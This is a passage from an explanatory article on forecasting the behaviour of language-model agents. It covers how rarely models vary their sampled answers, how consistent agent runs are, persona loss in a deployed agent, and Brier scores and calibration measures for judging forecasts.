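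Their main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it one-sentence personas stating a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party, followed by questions from American opinion surveys with five possible answers. They repeated each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. In 57 pairs, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 pairs, one answer came up in more than 90% of calls. Entropy averaged 0.21 bits (0.145 nats) out of a possible 2.32 bits. Anyone with a record of these calls could have predicted the next answer very accurately.

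The model could still describe how people's answers vary. Jang and colleagues compared its answers with the real survey results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The pooled answers of 100 personas were 0.46 from the survey results, and matching the personas to the actual respondents did not help (0.48). When the researchers asked the model, without a persona, what share of people would choose each answer, the distance was 0.22.

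*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had found a similar gap in GPT-4. GPT-4's descriptions of a group's opinions were 0.229 away from the truth, and its lists of 30 simulated answers were 0.278 away. The probabilities it gave to the answer tokens were 0.550 away, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.363).

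These distances measure how well a model matches people, but the gap also matters when predicting agents. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. A forecaster who expected GPT-4o to follow the first instruction would have forecast 70% for A and got a Brier score of 0.09, whereas a forecast of 100% would have got a perfect score of 0.

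Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. The scores of the two options were 14.75 apart, so by the temperature formula a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

Rewording the instruction helps only somewhat. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to output 0 or 1 with a stated probability. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s from Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 25 percentage points. With the best wording that gave both probabilities, it was off by 12 points. The best wording differed between models, and asking them to reason first did not reliably help.

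A company that wants its purchasing agent to send 30% of orders for a manual check should therefore make the random choice in ordinary code, so that the forecaster knows the rate exactly. Alternatively, the code can give the model a random number, since Gu and colleagues found that leading models can convert one into a draw from a simple distribution.

### Where the lack of variation comes from

Post-training appears to be responsible for much of the problem. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published a version from every stage of training. They gave each version five distributions to sample from and measured the average distance between its answers and the instructions:

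| Stage | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so the researchers also compared two models built from the same Qwen base. The distance was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for a version with further pre-training (much of it on code), and 0.540 for a version trained to follow instructions.

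A plausible reason is that post-training usually rewards the best single answer, so giving that answer every time is optimal. However, the training stages build on one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much each would contribute by itself. The comparisons also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and even the versions without post-training were unreliable.

### Other and newer models

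Jang and colleagues repeated the survey comparison with three small open models, and describing did better than sampling in all three. They also gave five larger models some of the artificial tests, including picking a random whole number from 1 to 100 and following the 70–30 instruction.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Most common answer under 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
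| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 varied its answers far more than the others, so the problem isn't equally severe in all newer models. Even so, when told to choose evenly among five numbers, it chose one of them 46% of the time. The larger models did not answer the repeated persona questions, so the 57% figure applies only to GPT-4o.

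Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested several newer Gemini models on a task closer to an agent's work. The model played a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, A to D, and the prompt told it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B in almost all other cases. An attacker who knew this could target the server it inspected least and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a random patrol. The attacker's success rate would be 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

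The attacker in this example is forecasting the next inspection. If the patrol were truly random, the best possible hit rate would be 25%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it is 70%. To reach 70%, the attacker has to find out that Gemini picks C most often, which can't be learned from the prompt.

Models may vary more when they can see their earlier choices. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write a long list of numbers in stated proportions within a single reply. At each step, some models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, gave almost all the probability to one number. Others, including GPT-4o, gave probabilities closer to the stated proportions. When those proportions were nearly equal, both groups' lists matched them fairly well. So GPT-4o can vary its values within one reply, even though it tends to repeat itself across separate calls. A purchasing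 agent that handles 20 orders in one run may likewise vary its decisions more than 20 agents would if each handled one order.

### Repeatable answers that nobody knows in advance

Low entropy makes an agent's answer repeatable, but someone who has never run the agent may still be unable to predict it. In the test above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in every call, so its entropy was zero. A forecaster who knew only that the model always picks the same number would have had 100 candidates, or 6.6 bits of uncertainty. A forecaster who guessed 42 after reading about GPT-4o would have been wrong every time.

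Statisticians call uncertainty from the random draw aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. The distinction matters to a forecaster because test runs reduce only the epistemic part. Herbold and Lemmerich leave the distinction out of their framework, partly because they consider it irrelevant for many practical purposes.

Suppose a new purchasing agent either always approves a certain type of order or always declines it, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. The best forecast is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. After one test run, the forecaster can predict every later run perfectly. But if an agent approves 70% of such orders, the expected score can't fall below 0.21, however many test runs the forecaster sees.

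A test run is fully informative only about the exact prompt it used. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same personas and survey questions but randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The average entropy of the answers rose from 0.145 to 0.562 nats. Changes to spacing, punctuation and an introductory phrase had almost no effect (0.149 nats). The model often gave the same answer each time to one version of a question and a different answer to another version. Someone who knows the persona and the question but not the exact prompt therefore has several times as much uncertainty about the answer as someone who has the full prompt and a record of its results.

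Even the order of the options can change which one a model favours. When Gu, De and colleagues asked a model to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". The favourites included the third item both times, so position probably mattered more than meaning, which few people would predict from the prompt alone.

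Repeatability also affects how much knowing the persona helps a forecaster. If an agent gives the same answer in every run, changing its persona either switches it to a different answer or has no effect. With standard prompts in the survey experiment, the answers of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas differed significantly on 27 of 50 questions. On 6 questions, all the personas gave the same answer, so a forecaster who had already seen one answer gained nothing from knowing the persona.

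## How runs diverge and personas fade over many steps

Most forecasts so far concern a single decision. A run is a series of decisions, so forecasting it depends on how the uncertainties of its steps combine. Over a long run, the role description may also lose influence or drop out of the input.

### Multiplying over 20 steps

Suppose a purchasing agent takes 20 steps to process an order, and a forecaster predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability of predicting the whole sequence correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even at 0.99 per step, the probability is only about 82%.

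For most purposes, this makes prediction look harder than it is. The company wants to know whether the agent will approve the order, and an agent that checks the price before the budget may reach the same decision as one that checks the budget first.

Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose the agent follows its usual route in 95% of runs and a completely different one in the other 5%. A forecaster who always predicts the usual route gets each step right 95% of the time, and the whole sequence right equally often. At the other extreme, suppose every run departs from the usual route at exactly one of the 20 steps, with each step equally likely to be the one that differs. The forecaster still gets 95% of the steps right but never predicts a whole run correctly.

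In real agents, errors seem to cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones. Limiting the input to the most recent turns improved performance significantly, but this only works for tasks that don't depend on anything older. Harmless random differences also stay in the input, so Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to be more likely to diverge in substance as well as wording.

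### Running the same task ten times

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much an agent's actions vary when it repeats the same task. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required combining facts from several texts. At each step, the agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its final answer. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model.

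| Model | Sequences in 10 runs (temperature 0.7) | Sequences in 5 runs (temperature 0.7) | Sequences in 5 runs (temperature 0) | Variation in run length, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 69% |

(The five-run columns cover only 20 questions. The last column is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by its mean, from a separate test with 50 software tasks.)

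The models rank in the same order for consistency on the questions and the software tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Consistency may therefore be partly a property of the model that carries over between tasks. Run length alone doesn't explain it, since Claude averaged 53 steps on the software tasks and Llama 28.

Software settings also affect how much runs diverge. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in over 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. A forecaster who knew only the model and its temperature could have greatly overestimated how much the agent's actions would vary.

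Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 18.8% for all four models together. Mehta's explanation is that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. The exact timing is uncertain because, by another measure in the paper, agreement between Claude's runs at step 2 was only 74%. That is too low to fit the 4–6% figure unless the two measures count actions differently.

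*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) also found that runs diverged early. The study ran each of 739 questions ten times through a document-search agent that a company was already using, and most of the divergence began when the agent planned what to look up.

Runs that took different paths often reached the same answer. Llama took at least four different paths on 104 of Mehta's 200 questions, yet its most common answer was correct on about 73% of those. But on 10% of the questions, Claude took no more than two paths and its most common answer was marked wrong, although some of these answers were correct but worded differently. Someone who had seen a few of those runs could have predicted the mistake.

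### The same tools with different details

Office work gives agents more tools to choose from. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, sending emails and valuing stock, and ran each task ten times per model at temperature 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

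Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87. The details agents passed to the tools, such as search terms, dates and message texts, had an average overlap of only 0.69. The final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

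Consistency in the choice of tools was also a better predictor of success than consistency in the details, which had no significant relationship with success. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their tool sequences were most consistent, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. Many of the differences in detail were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice", but they can also include the quantity in a purchase order, so a company should not assume that they are harmless.

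Runs first diverged within the first two steps about 60% of the time, but even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left few later steps at which runs could diverge. The clarity of the request mattered more. On deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the overlap in details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the clearer tasks.

Neither Mehta nor Yagubyan varied the persona. Their results show how much an agent's behavior varies when its description stays the same, but a different description might make it more or less consistent.

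### Scores for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose separate scores for outcomes, paths and costs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

This is the best possible Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), rescaled so that 0 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. If we count approvals instead of successes, the "cautious" purchasing agent scores 0.16 and the "bold" one 0.64. The researchers ran each task only five times, which inflates the measured score by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5 on average. An agent that succeeded half the time would therefore score about 0.2 instead of 0.

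For paths, one score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of actions using the same edit count as Yagubyan. Suppose a travel agent books a hotel, then a flight, then confirms in one run, but books the flight before the hotel in another. The frequencies are identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three steps, so the second score is 0.33.

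Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general research tasks and airline customer service, setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Some gap between the scores for action type and order is inevitable, because two runs with the same order must also have the same frequencies, but runs with the same frequencies can differ in order.

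Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also included resistance to disruption and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a more capable model will produce more consistent outcomes.

### Recursive Semantic Divergence

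Path scores normally require finished runs. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, instead estimate how much two runs will disagree from any given point onwards. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start two independent runs from the same point, with the same history.
2. Compare their actions at each step. The disagreement is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear.
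3. Multiply the disagreement by 1 at the first step, 0.8 at the second, 0.8² at the third and so on, so that distant steps count less.
4. Add up the results and average them over many pairs of runs.

In symbols, the score is

U = E[d₀ + 0.8d₁ + 0.8²d₂ + …],

where dₜ is the disagreement *t* steps ahead and E is the average over pairs. It is recursive because U equals the expected disagreement now plus 0.8 times the expected score from the next step. The maximum is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

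For the two travel bookings, the first two steps count as contradictions and the confirmations as equivalent, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. Both runs book the same trip, so the score greatly exaggerates the uncertainty for someone who only wants to predict the result.

If U is low, one kind of action must be likely at the next step. When U is 0.1, for example, the expected disagreement at that step can't exceed 0.1, because later disagreements are never negative. Non-equivalent actions add at least 0.5, so two runs can choose them at most 20% of the time. The runs must then choose equivalent actions at least 80% of the time, which is possible only if one kind of action has a probability of at least 80%. The true probability may be higher. An agent that approves an order 95% of the time has an expected disagreement of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 on that decision. The "cautious" agent's expected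 disagreement is 0.42, twice its best Brier score.

Calculating the score exactly would take too many runs, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate it from the history so far. They then trained small Qwen models to achieve low scores. In seven of eight comparisons, the models' progress on tasks varied less from run to run, relative to the average. In the eighth it varied more, partly because a model failed more often at one task and its average progress there fell from 0.375 to 0.125. A low score suggests that a few trial runs will predict later ones well, but it doesn't indicate what the agent will do.

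### From reasoning to conclusion to action

Within a single step, an agent usually reasons, reaches a conclusion and then acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined these transitions in poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action for every hand. The agents wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in only 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

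A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave a mismatch rate of 22–26%. Most of those mismatches were false positives, because agents often mention options they go on to reject.

The larger problem was that agents' conclusions did not always follow from their reasoning. In a further test, agents also wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, and a rule for comparing the two. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against a required 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the gap was more than 5 points, but it decided only to match the bet because the hand seemed marginal.

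Such misapplications made up 33% of the errors Wang could classify for Haiku, but only 8% for DeepSeek. The rest came from poor estimates of the chance of winning and from borderline hands. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of misapplication from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Wang compared the stages of single decisions and did not repeat the same hand many times, so the study shows where errors arise but does not isolate random variation. Haiku's errors are nearly always in the same direction, so a forecaster can expect it to play more cautiously than its rule implies. The stated conclusion predicts the action even better, but it comes only moments beforehand.

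The study also tested a "tight-aggressive" persona, a player who bets hard on a few strong hands. Haiku matched the calculated action in 55.5% of decisions with this persona and 53.1% with a plain prompt, a difference well within chance. The match rate is also a poor test of a persona, since an agent could change its style completely and match the calculated action just as often.

### Why a run can become more predictable as it continues

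Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models are more certain about the next token when reading their own text, which works against uncertainty building up over an agent's steps. They had five models answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's uncertainty (entropy) about the next token as it read its own answers and those of the others. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Across the paper's experiments, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

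The persona also affected entropy. The researchers generated text with Llama 3.1 70B under eight personas, then had the same model read the text under each persona. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. An assigned persona may therefore make an agent slightly less predictable than the default, and changing the persona partway through a run may add more uncertainty.

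Part of the explanation is surprise, the log score of the model's prediction for each token it reads. The researchers found that the entropy of the model's next prediction rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after one that was less surprising. In chat format, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Directly changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed the entropy of its output, which suggests that surprise is a cause of the changes in entropy.

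An agent's behavior is easier to predict when the forecaster can watch the start of a run. An agent that starts by checking the budget may become very likely to continue in the same way, while another run of the same agent may start differently and become just as likely to continue that way. In that case, each run is easy to predict from its early steps but not from the prompt alone.

The experiments used simple questions and models much less capable than the leading ones. An agent's input also contains web pages, files and other text the model didn't write. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test the effect on inputs where such text alternates with the model's own.

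### When the software stops sending the persona

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it could not message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

The agent lost its persona because the software added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21 messages of conversation history remained. The agent had just handled a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check for work, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition had caused the loss. But 46 tests with the persona in the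 system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, produced no failures.

The main experiment compared sessions where the software sent the persona on every turn with sessions where it sent the persona only on the first. A user's message arrived after 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats. The agent failed in 37 of the 40 sessions with the persona sent only on the first turn, and in none of the 20 with it sent on every turn. Failures included treating Paul as another person, not recognising the chat channel and replying with a code meant only for heartbeats. In the first-turn-only group, all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so the persona did not fade gradually as heartbeats accumulated.

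Follow-up experiments showed that the conversation could sometimes sustain the persona by itself. In 20 sessions, the system prompt no longer contained the persona, and a human conversation full of references to Paul's identity replaced the heartbeats. The agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of these sessions. This fits the earlier account in which everything in the input is evidence about the character. However, the human conversation differed from the heartbeats in both content and source, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

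Restoring the persona for the user's message prevented the failure in all ten sessions. The missing part of the system prompt also contained information about the chat channel, and losing that information might have explained some of the failures. But restoring the prompt without the explicit channel label also prevented the failure in all ten sessions.

The loss of the persona often didn't show in the agent's replies. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, the agent replied normally in all ten sessions, but when asked directly who it was, it identified itself as Claude every time. In the main experiment, the user corrected each failing agent, and 13 of 37 went back to normal conversation. In a larger test of recovered agents, only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", whereas all 17 agents that had the persona throughout did. Fraile Navarro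 revised the categories for these answers after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

These experiments cover one model and one set of software, and they measure how the agent identified itself, not how it made practical decisions, so we don't know whether a purchasing agent that lost its persona would also approve more orders. In the example with two possible officers, removing the word "cautious" would raise the approval rate for a first order from 70% back to 80%, but a history of cautious decisions in the same run might keep the rate lower. A forecaster should at least check what the software sends to the model on each turn, since a description saved in a file has no effect unless it reaches the model.

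### Summaries and gradual drift

When a long run's history outgrows the model's input, the software replaces it with a summary. This step, known as compaction, can also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Forcing models with very long inputs to compact earlier barely changed their benchmark scores, so benchmarks may not reveal the loss. A persona in the system prompt should survive if the software resends it, but an instruction the user gave only once in conversation, such as "be careful with the budget", might not.

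Behaviour can change even when the persona stays in the prompt, as it did in the 18-turn conversations about ADHD symptoms. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models for changes in their default assistant persona during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction did not reliably reverse the drift. A forecaster therefore needs to measure the same model's behaviour later in a run as well as in the first few steps.

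## How to score a forecast and test its calibration

A single run can't prove a forecast such as "a 70% chance that the agent will approve" right or wrong. Researchers have to score many forecasts against their outcomes, and most of the methods for doing so come from meteorology.

### Why the hit rate is not enough

In 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published tornado forecasts that had been correct more than 95% of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the figures:

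| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.2%.

Yet Finley's forecasts were informative, because tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings but less than 1% of his all-clears. The hit rate didn't reflect this because tornadoes were so rare that even a good warning was probably wrong.

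Knowing the purchasing agent's persona doesn't improve the hit rate either, because "approve" is the best guess whether the agent is "cautious" (70% approval) or "bold" (90%).

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives them a worse expected score. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

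Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper, such as the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0. For the cautious agent, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100% has an expected difference of 0.30, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score squares the difference, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. For *N* forecasts *f* and outcomes *y*, it is

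B = Σ (f − y)² / N.

Like the log score, the Brier score is strictly proper, as the section on random sampling showed. The two differ most on extreme forecasts, because the Brier penalty for one forecast can't exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Some papers also calculate the Brier score by adding up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every option, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast.

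### The right direction but a worse score

Suppose half the runs use the "cautious" description and half the "bold" one. A forecaster reads both and predicts approval with a probability of 50% for the cautious agent and 100% for the bold one. The expected Brier scores are:

- Cautious: 0.7 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.25
- Bold: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.10 = 0.10
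- Average: (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175

The base-rate forecast ignores the persona and says 80% every time:

- Cautious: 0.7 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.028 + 0.192 = 0.22
- Bold: 0.9 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10
- Average: (0.22 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.16

The forecaster correctly predicted that the bold agent approves more often, but predicted a gap of 50 percentage points when the true gap is 20. That error was large enough that ignoring the role descriptions would have produced a better forecast.

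A forecaster can exaggerate the gap between the two rates and still beat the base-rate forecast, as long as the predicted gap is less than twice the true one. If the two forecasts are *d* points below and above the 80% average, each misses the true rate by the difference between *d* and 10, while the base-rate forecast misses each by 10. The forecaster therefore scores better when *d* is between 0 and 20. Forecasts of 60% and 100% would tie with the base rate at 0.16. Forecasts of 75% and 85%, which understate the gap, would score 0.1525, achieving three-quarters of the possible improvement.

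The log score penalizes exaggeration more severely. A forecast of 100% makes it infinite if the bold agent declines even one order. Even if the forecaster had said 99%, the expected score would have been 0.84 bits, worse than the 0.72 bits for the base-rate forecast.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score can mean that the forecaster knew nothing, or that the forecaster knew something and expressed it in the wrong numbers. In 1973, Murphy published a formula that separates these two possibilities:

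Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the terms, we group the forecasts by their stated value. If the forecaster used the value *f*ₖ in *n*ₖ of *N* cases, the behaviour occurred in a share *o*ₖ of those cases, and *ō* is its overall frequency, then

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different frequencies.

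Siegert gives a more intuitive derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed when the forecaster used that value. The resulting improvement in the Brier score is the reliability term, and the corrected forecasts' improvement over always forecasting the base rate is the resolution term.

| Forecasts (cautious, bold) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
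|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50%, 100% | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| 75%, 85% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.1525 |
| 70%, 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The forecaster who said 50% and 100% has the same resolution as the perfect forecaster. Someone with a record of these forecasts could make them perfect by reading "50%" as 70% and "100%" as 90%. Without this correction, the forecasts score worse than the base rate, because a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out.

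The same correction improves Finley's Brier score. Treating his forecasts as 100% and 0% gives a score of 0.034, which is worse than the 0.018 he would have got by always forecasting the base rate of 1.8%. Reading his warnings as 28% and his all-clears as 0.9% lowers the score to 0.015, although this uses frequencies that nobody knew in advance. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, including for choices with more than two options.

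### Skill relative to a simpler forecast

A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the reference's score:

skill = 1 − B / B(reference).

Relative to the base rate, the forecaster who said 50% and 100% has a skill of 1 − 0.175/0.16, or −9%. The perfect forecaster has a skill of 6%, which equals the persona's share of the variance among single runs. A skill of 6% can therefore be the best achievable.

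The result depends heavily on the reference. In the earlier example with two suppliers, knowing both the order and the persona improved the best Brier score from 0.25 to 0.15, a skill of 40%. But knowing the order alone gave 0.16, and measured against that reference, adding the persona gives a skill of only 6%. Siegert warns that the overall average is often a poor reference, and recommends the forecast people would fall back on if they had no better one.

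Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters predicted exactly the same cases, since some cases are harder to predict than others. They also note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper scoring rule. For the Brier skill score, the advantage of misstating one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

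### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the forecasts on the horizontal axis and the observed frequencies on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts are on the diagonal. The forecaster who said 50% and 100% has one point above the diagonal, at (50%, 70%), and one below it, at (100%, 90%). A line through the two points is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of forecasters who exaggerate.

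Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. For this forecaster it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. ECE is zero for the perfect forecaster, but also for the base-rate forecast, which doesn't distinguish between the personas.

Forecasts can become much worse even as their calibration improves. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method of correcting image classifiers' probabilities that earlier researchers had recommended for its low calibration error. On a dataset with ten categories, the method reduced the calibration term of the Brier score by 86%, but the overall Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified images rose from 4.9% to 11.0%.

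When forecasters use many different values, few forecasts share the same value, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster confuses the two personas and says 90% for the cautious agent and 70% for the bold one. With narrow bins, the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from chance variation, binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is but never larger.

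Narrow bins make even a perfect forecaster look somewhat miscalibrated, because each bin contains few runs. If a bin contains 20 runs of the cautious agent, all with the correct forecast of 70%, the observed frequency will differ from 70% by 8 percentage points on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many forecasts would mean twice as many bins.

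The number of bins can also affect ECE when forecasts cluster on a few round numbers. GPT-5.2 mostly stated confidences such as 90%, 95% and 100% on a broad knowledge test, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. One remedy is to group such forecasts by their exact value. Another is isotonic regression, which Resin recommends. It finds the frequencies that best fit the outcomes without falling as the forecast rises, so the data determine the groups.

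### Choices with several options

Suppose the purchasing agent can also refer an order to a manager, and that it approves 70% of the time, declines 20% and refers 10%. A forecaster says 60%, 25% and 15%. The total variation distance, used earlier to compare models with survey results, is

0.5 × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

The forecast therefore misjudges the probability of any option, or any group of options, by at most 10 percentage points.

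This distance is meaningful only when the forecast is compared with frequencies from many runs. For a single run, it equals 1 minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the agent's true rates are 70% for "approve" and 20% and 10% for the other two options, a forecast of exactly those rates has an average distance of 0.46, while a forecast of 100% for "approve" scores better, at 0.30. The log score or the Brier score over all three options is better for ranking forecasters on single runs.

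Random variation also increases the distance. With only 20 runs, the measured frequencies would differ from the true ones by about 0.10 on average, so a perfect forecast would appear as far off as the forecast above actually is.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, recommend asking which distribution a model produces and which it should match. A behavioural forecast should match how often the agent itself takes each action, not how often a person would.

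### How many runs are enough

With 20 runs at a true rate of 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so 20 runs are too few to reliably distinguish 70% from 90%.

Researchers plan the number of runs by choosing a test's power, which is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per persona is approximately

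n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

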